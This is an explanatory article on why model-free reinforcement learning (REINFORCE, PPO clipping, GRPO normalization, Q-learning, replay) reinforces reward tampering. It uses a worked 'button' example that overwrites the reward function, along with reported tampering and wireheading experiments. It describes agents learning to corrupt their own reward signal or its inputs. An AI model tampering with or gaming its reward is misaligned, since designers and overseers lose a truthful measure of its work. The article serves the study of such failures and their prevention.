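# Why a Tampered Reward Signal Reinforces Tampering in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning

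## Reward signals, model-free updates and tampering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves its behavior by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that rates how things are going. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Reward tampering occurs when the agent's own actions interfere with the process that produces the reward, so that the reward rises even though the agent's work has not improved.

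A model-free agent can learn to tamper with its reward without planning to. If an action happens to inflate the reward, the learning rule credits that action, and the agent takes it more often. Some agents may instead tamper deliberately, by working out how their reward arises and attacking a weak point. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) left open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward process, and cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. For model-free learners, the update rule largely settles the question, since it can reinforce tampering without such reasoning.

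### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$, such as a position in a maze or the text of a conversation so far. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it can involve chance. For example, in a given state the agent might go left 70% of the time and right 30%. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

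Learning aims at more than the next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step $t$ as the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away contributes 0.86 to the return, and one that is 17 steps away contributes 0.84, so a learner gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The return can also be written as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which is this step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

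The return links a tampering action to the rewards that follow it. Breaking a reward process may well produce no reward at the time, with the inflated rewards arriving later, while the agent is doing something else. A learning rule therefore has to determine which earlier actions to strengthen when a reward comes late, which is called the credit assignment problem. An older survey with the same main title as Murphy's, *Reinforcement Learning*, ranks credit assignment over time as the biggest problem a reinforcement learner faces. Researchers have spent decades improving credit assignment, and a method that credits a good opening move in chess for a later win will credit a tampering action for later inflated rewards just as well.

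### What a model-free update receives

In reinforcement learning, a model predicts the next state, and usually the reward, that will follow an action. Model-based methods learn such a model and use it to work out a policy. Model-free methods skip the model and improve the policy, or an estimate of how well actions turn out, directly from experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, divides model-free methods by what they represent. Value-based methods estimate the expected return and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy optimization methods represent the policy explicitly and adjust its parameters to raise the return.

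Both kinds fit a general form that Murphy gives for a learning algorithm:

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy (in a neural network, its weights), $a_t$ for the action, $z_t$ for the agent's internal summary of its situation, and $r_t$ for the reward. The reward is a single number with no record of its origin, so a reward of 10 has the same effect on the update whether it came from ten finished jobs or from a crossed wire. Some methods store past steps and learn from them later, but they also store the reward as a number.

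An ordinary model-free update uses the agent's observations to determine which situation to credit for a reward. Those observations could contain traces of tampering, such as a camera image of a pressed button, but the update has no step that uses such evidence to give a suspicious reward less weight. A visible button may even help the agent learn to press it, since it makes the situation in which pressing it yields reward easier to recognize.

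Having a model does not by itself prevent tampering. The standard agent that Everitt and colleagues give in pseudo-code uses a model to predict the total reward under each possible policy and picks the policy with the highest total. If the predictions include the inflated rewards, this agent tampers deliberately. However, the designer can instead have the model predict events and then score them with a reward function of the designer's choosing. This option isn't available for a plain model-free learner, which doesn't predict events and learns only from the rewards it receives.

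### Observed and intended reward

Textbook problems treat the reward function as part of the problem statement, out of the agent's reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), which presents a simulation platform for studying tampering, calls this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent receives always matches the true one. The assumption holds in most simulators because the channel that delivers the reward sits outside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can't affect it. It is doubtful outside a simulator. A 2020 DeepMind post on agents that exploit their instructions pointed out that any task specification exists physically somewhere, as a function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the world may be able to change either. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et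 al., 2020) warns that standard algorithms can perform poorly when this happens, because they are designed on the assumption that the reward function is secure.

Dropping the assumption means keeping three things apart. The implemented reward function is the actual program, device or person that turns events into numbers. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. The intended reward is the number the designer would have wanted the learner to receive for the same events. Everitt and colleagues write the observed reward at step $t$ as

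$$R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. The subscript on $\Theta$ is the important part, since it allows the function to change from one step to the next. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, with a $\Theta_*$ that stays fixed whatever the agent does.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designer's intended reward is +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock. But the implemented reward function reads its two weights from squares on the grid, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. A standard agent does best by setting both weights to +1 and then pushing every rock and diamond into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the observed reward is 3 and the intended reward is −1.

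In this grid, the implemented reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds at the start of the episode, and a visit to the user's square corrects it. The function in place before any tampering may therefore not be the intended one. Not every change to the function is tampering, either, since the designer welcomes this correction. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the function as influencing it in a way that breaks the conditions under which the designer expected it to work.

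### Where an agent can interfere

The most direct target is the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets particular sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to write its own score. In a biological precedent from 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever to receive the stimulation. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats neglected food and sleep to do so. Many reward functions are now trained on human feedback, so an agent can also tamper indirectly by influencing the people or the data that train the function. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering with the function too, because it changes the function.

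An agent can also leave the reward function intact and feed it false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of their grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and the reward function counts them.

An agent can also tamper with the reward value itself, after the reward function or supervisor has produced it and before the learner reads it. REALab focuses on this stored feedback. It represents the reward as the distance between two blocks in the simulated world, with no separate reward channel, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the reading until the next reward overwrites it, while moving the other, the base block, corrupts every later reading too.

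These routes are interchangeable for a learning rule. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering with the reward function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, provided the observed rewards are identical. The route still matters a good deal to a designer, because an intact function that receives the full history of observations and actions can in principle return a low reward when the agent has blinded its camera. Everitt and colleagues note that this defense fails once the agent has replaced the function, because the original no longer determines the reward.

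Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward function that stays intact. DeepMind's post describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track led the agent to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In both cases, the reward function ran as written on accurate inputs, and the correct output reached the learner. Kumar and colleagues distinguish between inaccurate feedback, where the designer supplied the wrong numbers, and insecure feedback, where the right numbers are corrupted before they reach the learner.

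Credit assignment strengthens flipping the block exactly as it strengthens reward tampering, but scoring the behavior again with the original reward function can distinguish the two. The flipped block still scores high because its reward function never changed. Behavior that overwrote the reward function can score far lower under the original, and a training method might use that gap. Rescoring doesn't detect false inputs, because the original function will count the same fake diamonds again.

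Overwriting the reward function is clearly tampering, but some other cases are hard to separate from gaming. In one of DeepMind's examples, an agent learned to hover between the camera and an object so that a human judge believed it had grasped the object. This can be seen as gaming a fallible judge or as tampering with the judge's inputs, and Everitt and colleagues themselves describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. The terms also vary. "Wireheading", a word that goes back to the rats, covers much of the same ground. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it to mean manipulating the measurement of reward, and counts it as one part of reward hacking, a broad term for getting reward in unintended ways.

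### The button

An example episode has three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent chooses between "work" and "press" at step one and always works at steps two and three. Under the original reward function, work gives a reward of 1 per step. Press gives 0 and overwrites the reward function, so that work at steps two and three gives 10 each. The designer restores the original function before the next episode, so every episode starts with the same choice under the same rules. To fit the notation, $S_t$ includes the agent's action at step $t$. After a press, $\Theta_1$ is the original function, and $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ are the altered one.

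| Behavior and scoring | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, observed reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Press, observed reward | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 |
| Press, scored by the original function | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |

In both of the last two rows, the agent presses once and works twice, and only the function that turns those events into numbers differs. The example assumes that the original function is the intended one, which was not the case in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, so 1.71 is also the intended return. Under the intended function, pressing loses the designer one step of work, although it gains 14.39 in observed reward.

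*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of agents that plan with a model, includes a grid with one tile that allows reward tampering. An agent that steps on it can replace every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, around $10^{16}$. In an experiment in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an agent had to learn a key-and-door task with the help of an additional, learned reward. All 20 training runs solved the task when the agent couldn't tamper, but only 4 of 20 did when it also had a free reset action that tampered with the additional reward. Late in training, the agent used this action more than 45 times in a typical episode. The drop in solved runs is stronger evidence than this count, because long failing episodes leave room for many resets.

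The total for working is 2.71. Pressing beats it by a wide margin if an update uses 17.1 as the total for pressing, but loses if the update uses 1.71. The rest of the discussion examines which of these two totals a given learning rule uses, and why.

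## How policy-gradient learning strengthens a tampering action

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed them. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced one such method, REINFORCE, and showed that its adjustments lie along the gradient of expected reward, the direction of steepest increase. In the button example, REINFORCE uses 17.1 as the return for pressing. PPO and GRPO, two later methods used to train language models, rescale or limit the update but start from the same observed return.

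### The REINFORCE update

A policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Its probability is a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(S_1)\prod_t \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\; p(S_{t+1}, r_t \mid S_t, A_t)$$

The $\pi_\theta$ factors belong to the agent and the $p$ factors to the environment. The goal is to raise the expected return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its gradient as follows. Changing $\theta$ changes how often each trajectory occurs, but not the return of a given trajectory, so the derivative acts only on $p_\theta(\tau)$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns the result back into an average over trajectories, which a learner can estimate by running episodes. Finally, the logarithm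 turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big]$$

REINFORCE estimates this average from sampled episodes and takes a step of size $\alpha$. Its usual form multiplies each action's term by the return from that action onward, since an action can't affect rewards that came before it:

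$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

(A strict treatment of discounting adds a factor $\gamma^{t-1}$, which equals 1 at the first step.) The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the action more likely. The observed return multiplies this gradient and appears nowhere else in the formula.

Tampering doesn't break any step of the derivation. If the state includes the reward function in force, $\Theta_t$, then the overwriting of this function by a press is part of the environment dynamics, $p(S_{t+1}, r_t \mid S_t, A_t)$, and drops out of the gradient with the rest of them. REINFORCE therefore still estimates the gradient of expected observed return correctly. The estimate fully reflects the agent's power over its own reward function, because presses and inflated returns occur together in the samples. As Uesato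 and colleagues point out, such an algorithm fails only from the designer's point of view.

The learner also never needs the gradient of the reward process. Computing it would take a formula for how reward changes with the agent's behavior, and nobody has one for a crossed wire or an undiscovered software bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents not having to differentiate through the environment as the attraction of the method, since running the policy and observing rewards is enough. REINFORCE can therefore strengthen the use of a bug that neither the designer nor the agent could describe, provided that the agent triggers it by chance.

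The training code multiplies by $G_t$ outside the policy, and the policy doesn't need to represent reward for this to work. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about this model-free setting, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. The essay notes that an agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get it. An agent that learned to press the button from REINFORCE updates alone could fit this description.

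### The button under a two-action policy

A softmax policy turns numerical preferences for actions into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference between the preferences matters. A single parameter $\theta$ can represent this difference, which equals the log-odds of pressing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of pressing. An agent that presses 1% of the time has log-odds of about −4.60.

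For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.99$ after a press and $-p = -0.01$ after choosing work. Multiplying by the returns gives the change in log-odds per unit of step size:

| Action in the sampled episode | How often | Change with observed returns | Change with the original function's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.01 | 17.1 × 0.99 = +16.929 | 1.71 × 0.99 = +1.693 |
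| Work | 0.99 | 2.71 × (−0.01) = −0.0271 | 2.71 × (−0.01) = −0.0271 |
| Average | | +0.142 | −0.0099 |

The formula $p(1-p)(G_{\text{press}} - G_{\text{work}})$ gives the same averages. The result is 0.01 × 0.99 × 14.39 ≈ +0.142 with the observed returns and 0.01 × 0.99 × (−1) = −0.0099 with the original function's returns.

In both columns, a single press makes pressing more likely because its return is positive. The columns differ in whether this increase outweighs the many small decreases from episodes in which the agent works. Under the original function it doesn't, so the probability of pressing slowly falls toward zero.

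With a step size of 0.1, one tampered episode raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −2.90 and the probability of pressing from 1% to 5.2%. The agent first presses in episode 100 on average, but the 99 working episodes before that lower the log-odds by only about 0.27 in total. At 5.2%, the agent samples the press more often, so the expected change in log-odds per episode is about 0.71 per unit of step size, five times what it was at 1%. This change peaks at about 3.60 when the agent presses half the time.

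The exact figures depend on how the policy stores its preferences. The notebook *Gradient Bandit* implements the textbook rule, which keeps a separate preference for each action. It raises one and lowers the other, so the log-odds move in the same direction but twice as far for the same step size.

### Baselines and advantages

Learning from raw returns is noisy because the update raises the probability of any action that gets a positive return, even a bad one. Most policy-gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the expected return in that state. The difference $G_t - b$ estimates the action's advantage and replaces $G_t$ in the update.

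A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives a short proof. Action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and anything that multiplies all of those gradients equally cancels out. For the button, 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × (−0.01) = 0. Inflating the reward equally for every action would cancel for the same reason, but the button's inflation doesn't cancel because it arrives only after a press.

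Suppose the agent has only ever worked and its baseline is 2.71. A working episode now has an advantage of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. A press has an advantage of 14.39 and raises the log-odds of pressing by 14.25 per unit of step size. Since presses make up 1% of episodes, the average change is again +0.142. If the learner instead received the original function's total of 1.71, the advantage of pressing would be −1, and a single press would lower the log-odds by 0.99. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), a thesis, explains that an action with a positive return should still become less likely if the expected return from that state was higher. With a baseline, whether a single press makes pressing more or less likely therefore depends on which of the two totals the learner receives.

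The baseline is usually learned too, and it lags behind the returns. In the version of REINFORCE that Murphy gives, the learner computes the advantage from the current estimate, then moves the estimate toward the observed return, using a separate step size. If each update closes 10% of the gap, the first press moves the baseline from 2.71 to 4.15, and a second press immediately afterward still has an advantage of 12.95. After nine presses in a row, the tenth has an advantage of about 5.6. But early presses are separated by working episodes, which pull the estimate back toward 2.71, so each press has nearly the full advantage of 14.39. A plain running average of past rewards, the baseline in lecture slides from McGill University (2023), can lag even more. After 99 working episodes, the first press moves such an average only from 2.71 to 2.85.

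This lag makes the early updates large, but the updates would favor pressing even with a perfect baseline. At a 1% pressing rate, the exact expected return is 2.854, which gives pressing an advantage of 14.25 and working an advantage of −0.14. Working episodes now also push slightly toward pressing, and the average update is still +0.142. Once the agent presses in nearly every episode, the baseline approaches 17.1. A working episode then has an advantage of about −14.39, so the updates strongly discourage the agent from working.

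### Clipping in PPO

Running episodes is expensive, and engineers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. Doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed limiting the change with a clipped objective. PPO compares an action's current probability with its probability when the agent collected the batch, and calls the ratio of the two $\rho$. For each sampled action with estimated advantage $\hat A$, it maximizes

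$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

When work on a batch begins, $\rho$ is 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, as Schulman and colleagues note. The first step therefore favors pressing as much as it would without clipping. Once a press is 20% more likely than at the start of the batch, its term stops contributing to the gradient for the rest of that batch. The next batch starts from the new probability and allows another 20% increase.

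Clipping tightly limits how much the probability of a rare action can increase. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, gives the example of an action with a probability of 1%, which can rise only to 1.2% when clipped at 0.2. For an action with a probability of 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it has no effect. *DAPO* raises the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 so that rare but useful actions can increase more, and *UP* (2026) calculates that a 1% action can then reach 1.28%. The higher limit also applies to a rare tampering action. If every batch contains a press and the probability of pressing grows by the full amount each time, it rises from 1% to more than 50% after 22 batches with the usual limit and after 16 with the higher one.

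Those counts include only the terms for sampled presses. If the baseline has risen above 2.71, working episodes have slightly negative advantages, and their terms can keep lowering the probability of work until it reaches 0.8 times its old value. In a two-action policy that starts at 1% pressing, this alone could in principle raise the probability of pressing to 20.8% within one batch.

Clipping also switches off a term only when the policy has already moved in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates have lowered the probability of pressing below 80% of its old value while the advantage of pressing is positive, the term for pressing stays active and raises the probability again.

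### Group-normalized advantages in GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, to train language models on mathematics without a learned baseline. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the other answers provide the comparison. For an answer with reward $R_i$ in a group, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

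where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. Because the mean comes from the same batch as the rewards, this baseline has no lag.

Suppose that seven of eight attempts earn a reward of $R$, and the eighth tampers and earns $R + x$. The group mean is $R + x/8$, so the tampering attempt is $7x/8$ above it and each of the others is $x/8$ below it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,x/8$. Dividing the deviations by it cancels $x$, so the tampering attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.65) and the others get $-1/\sqrt{7}$ (about −0.38), whatever the size of the inflation.

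The figure depends slightly on convention. Some derivations, including one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts and gives 2.47 here. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This weakens only tiny inflations. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

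For the button, a weaker kind of tampering makes the consequence visible. If the altered function paid 1.6 per step of work instead of 10, a press would return 0 + 1.44 + 1.296 = 2.736, barely more than the 2.71 for working. In a group of eight episodes with one press, the advantages of the press would be:

| Return received for the press | Difference from working | Advantage with the mean subtracted | Advantage in GRPO |
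|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 (altered function pays 10) | +14.39 | +12.59 | +2.65 |
| 2.736 (altered function pays 1.6) | +0.026 | +0.023 | +2.65 |
| 1.71 (original function) | −1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Normalization limits the effect of very large inflations. The reward of around $10^{16}$ in the AIXIjs demonstration would severely distort plain REINFORCE's updates, but would count for no more than 2.65 after normalization. Normalization also removes a protection against small inflations, which a learner would pick up slowly if its updates scaled with their size.

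Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the resulting update for a policy with a single log-odds parameter. When $k$ of $G$ answers are right and the rest wrong, it is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The result holds for any group with two reward levels, because normalization removes the difference in scale. One press in a group of eight therefore moves the log-odds by $\sqrt 7/8$, about 0.33 per unit of step size. At a 1% pressing rate, about 7.7% of groups contain at least one press, and the average update over all groups is about +0.026. REINFORCE's average update is larger for the large inflation, at +0.142, but for the small one it is only 0.00026, about a hundredth of the normalized average.

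A tampering attempt also gets a larger advantage when it is rare in its group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to lessons from training language models, observes that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, which inflates its advantages. If four of the eight attempts tampered, each of those four would get an advantage of 1 instead of 2.65. Tampering also lowers the honest attempts' advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes how one unsupported reward shifts the group's baseline and with it the advantages of all the other attempts. In the button example, seven episodes of ordinary work each receive −0.38, although the work has not changed.

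Experiments with intact reward functions show that normalization can greatly magnify small reward differences. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a length penalty of at most 0.3. When all five attempts at a problem failed, their rewards differed only in the penalty. In a typical case, normalization turned these differences into advantages of about ±1.4, while subtracting the mean without dividing would have given ±0.12. The model learned to give very short wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs. Without the division, it ended at 72%. A larger model on harder problems fell to 0% with the division and reached 68% without it. The results without division come from single runs, but removing it prevented the collapse at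 both model sizes.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave agents a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next as they worked through household tasks in a text-based simulation. The advantages reached similar sizes with the reward's coefficient set to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, and in each case the agents ended up completing 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought them back to the level of agents without the extra reward.

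Wang also proves that this cancellation requires the extra reward to account for most of the spread within the group. The calculation with $\sqrt 7$ meets that condition because the seven honest attempts score equally. If honest returns varied by a point from one attempt to the next, a gain of 0.026 would add little to the advantage. A huge inflation would still far exceed that variation and produce an advantage close to 2.65.

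*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends dropping the division for a different reason, namely that it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts only the mean (third column of the table). This makes the reinforcement of tampering proportional to the inflation again, but does not eliminate that reinforcement.

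### Credit for the rest of the episode

The update credits other actions along with the press. In the version of REINFORCE that uses the whole episode's return, every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Using only the return from each action onward narrows this only a little. Actions before the press still get credit for the inflated rewards, because those rewards come later, and so do actions between the press and the last inflated reward.

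GRPO in its usual form, with one reward per answer, spreads credit just as widely. *DeepSeekMath* assigns an answer's advantage to each of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If one command in a long answer alters the program that grades the answer, every token gets an advantage of 2.65, including those in the opening sentence and the code comments. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this gives the tokens of short successful answers larger updates than those of long ones. Each token in a 100-token tampering answer would get ten times the weight of a token in an equally rewarded 1,000-token answer, and tampering can easily take fewer tokens than doing the task.

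More samples separate the press from actions that happened alongside it. Suppose the agent also turns left or right before each episode, with equal probability and no effect on the return. It turns right, presses, and gets an advantage of 14.39. With a step size of 0.1, this update raises the probability of turning right from 50% to about 67%. Over many episodes, the agent presses after left turns as well as right turns, so the updates to turning cancel on average, while every press makes pressing more likely. Larger batches do this averaging within a single update, which reduces such accidental changes. But training doesn't systematically undo an accidental habit that has already formed, because a turn that doesn't affect the return has an expected update of zero, whereas a habit that reduced the return would fade.

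The agent can learn to distinguish the effects of two actions from samples only if one sometimes occurs without the other. If the button is behind a door, the agent must open the door before every press, so opening the door continues to be reinforced as long as it leads to presses. The agent can learn a whole sequence of preparatory steps this way, even though none of them alters the reward function.

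A state-dependent baseline can concentrate the credit on the press. If the agent's observations change after a press, the learned baseline for the second step gradually rises to 19, the inflated return from that step onward. Working at that step then has an advantage of zero because the baseline already includes the inflation, so it loses the credit it had been getting by accident. The press happens before the observations change, so its advantage stays at about 14 as long as presses are rare.

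## How value-based learning passes inflated reward back to the tampering action

Value-based methods choose actions from learned estimates much like a state-dependent baseline. They learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that follows from taking that action there, and they mostly take the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, the standard example, updates one estimate after every step:

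$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error. It compares the old estimate with the reward just observed plus the discounted value of the best next action. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping.

The reward process affects the update rule only through $r_t$. Pressing earns a reward of 0 at that step, and Q-learning updates the value of pressing before any inflated reward arrives. The inflated reward can therefore raise the value of pressing only through the value estimates for the steps in between.

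### The button under Q-learning

Suppose that the state shows whether the agent has overwritten the reward function, that the step size $\alpha$ is 1, and that all values start at 0. With a step size of 1, each update replaces the old estimate with the new target. Over three episodes in which the agent presses, the values change as follows:

| Pressing episode | Press at step 1 | Work at step 2, after a press | Work at step 3, after a press |
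|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 | 19 | 10 |

Over three working episodes, the value of working at step one rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. Both final values equal the observed returns that REINFORCE used, but Q-learning reaches them by moving the inflation back one step per episode. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes the same process in animal learning. Once a state reliably precedes reward, arriving in that state produces its own prediction error, which reinforces the actions that led there.

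After the first press, the value of pressing is still 0, below the value of working, so an agent that always took the highest-valued action would never press again. Q-learners therefore explore, usually by taking a random action some fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10%, the agent presses in about 5% of episodes, and the second press comes about 20 episodes after the first. The second press raises the value of pressing to 9, above the 2.71 for working, and from then on the agent presses whenever it isn't exploring. REINFORCE, by contrast, made pressing more likely after a single press.

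Smaller step sizes, which are normal in practice, slow the passing of inflated reward back to the tampering action. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a settled value of 2.71 for working, the value of pressing is still only 0.09 after two presses and 0.80 after five. It exceeds the value of working on the tenth press. A learner that moved its estimate 10% of the way toward the full observed return would reach that point on the second press.

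Exploration only delays tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that Q-learning with a separate stored value for each state and action converges to the policy that maximizes expected observed reward. This is the textbook guarantee that the algorithm works, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action. In the button example, it means that the agent ends up pressing the button.

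### Multi-step returns, traces and replay

Multi-step returns deliver this credit faster than one-step bootstrapping because they add up several observed rewards before using an estimate. With two-step returns and a step size of 1, the target for the first press is 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 0 = 9, so the estimated value of pressing immediately overtakes that of working. With three-step returns, the target for the first press is the full 17.1.

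Eligibility traces blend these options. The learner keeps a fading record of recent actions, and each prediction error updates all of them in proportion to what is left of their trace, which shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step. In the first pressing episode, the prediction errors at steps two and three are both 10, so the press receives

$$9\lambda + 8.1\lambda^2$$

The $\lambda$-return equals the one-step result of 0 at $\lambda = 0$ and the full return of 17.1 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about 6.5, which already exceeds the value of working.

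Multi-step returns also carry bad consequences back faster. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments, included a flask of whisky worth 5 points on the way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking it made 90% of the agent's later moves random. A one-step Q-learner drank because its updates valued the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. With three-step returns, it quickly learned to avoid the flask. A longer return includes more of what actually happened after an action, whether random moves or inflated rewards.

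Many value-based learners also store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. In the button example, one pressing episode leaves three entries. If the learner replays them from last to first with a step size of 1, the values become 10, 19 and 17.1 in one pass. Replaying them in random order takes a few more passes, but the agent doesn't need to press the button again.

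Replay can use the same transition many times. Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, with a buffer of the latest 10,000 transitions and a batch of 64 drawn after every 2 steps, so the learner used each transition 32 times on average before it left the buffer. Their buffer also favored transitions with large prediction errors, such as a reward of 10 where the learner expected 1. If a designer discovers the button and removes it, the tampered transitions stay in the buffer with their inflated rewards and continue to raise the value of pressing for up to 10,000 more steps.

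### How much inflation tampering needs

Tampering usually costs something, such as the step of work that the agent gives up by pressing. Uesato and colleagues work out when the inflation outweighs this cost in a one-step setting. A supervisor rates each action, the rating already takes long-term consequences into account, and the learner simply maximizes the rating it observes ($\gamma = 0$). One state is corrupted, and arriving there adds a fixed amount $L$ to the observed rating. Let $a^*$ be the action with the best true rating $F$, and let $a'$ be an action that is more likely to lead to the corrupted state, by a margin of $\Delta p$. The learned values then differ by

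$$Q(a') - Q(a^*) = L\,\Delta p - \big[F(a^*) - F(a')\big]$$

The tampering action $a'$ gets a higher value than the best action if the inflation $L$ times the extra probability of reaching the corrupted state exceeds the loss in true feedback. If tampering forfeits 1 point and succeeds one time in ten, an inflation of just over 10 is enough. If the best action also reaches the corrupted state by accident 4% of the time, the difference in probability falls to 6 percentage points and the inflation has to exceed about 16.7. No inflation can change the ranking if both actions reach that state equally often, but a large enough $L$ can change it if $a'$ reaches the state even slightly more often. The proof doesn't require $a'$ to look like tampering, so it could be a slightly clumsier way of doing the task that occasionally knocks a sensor.

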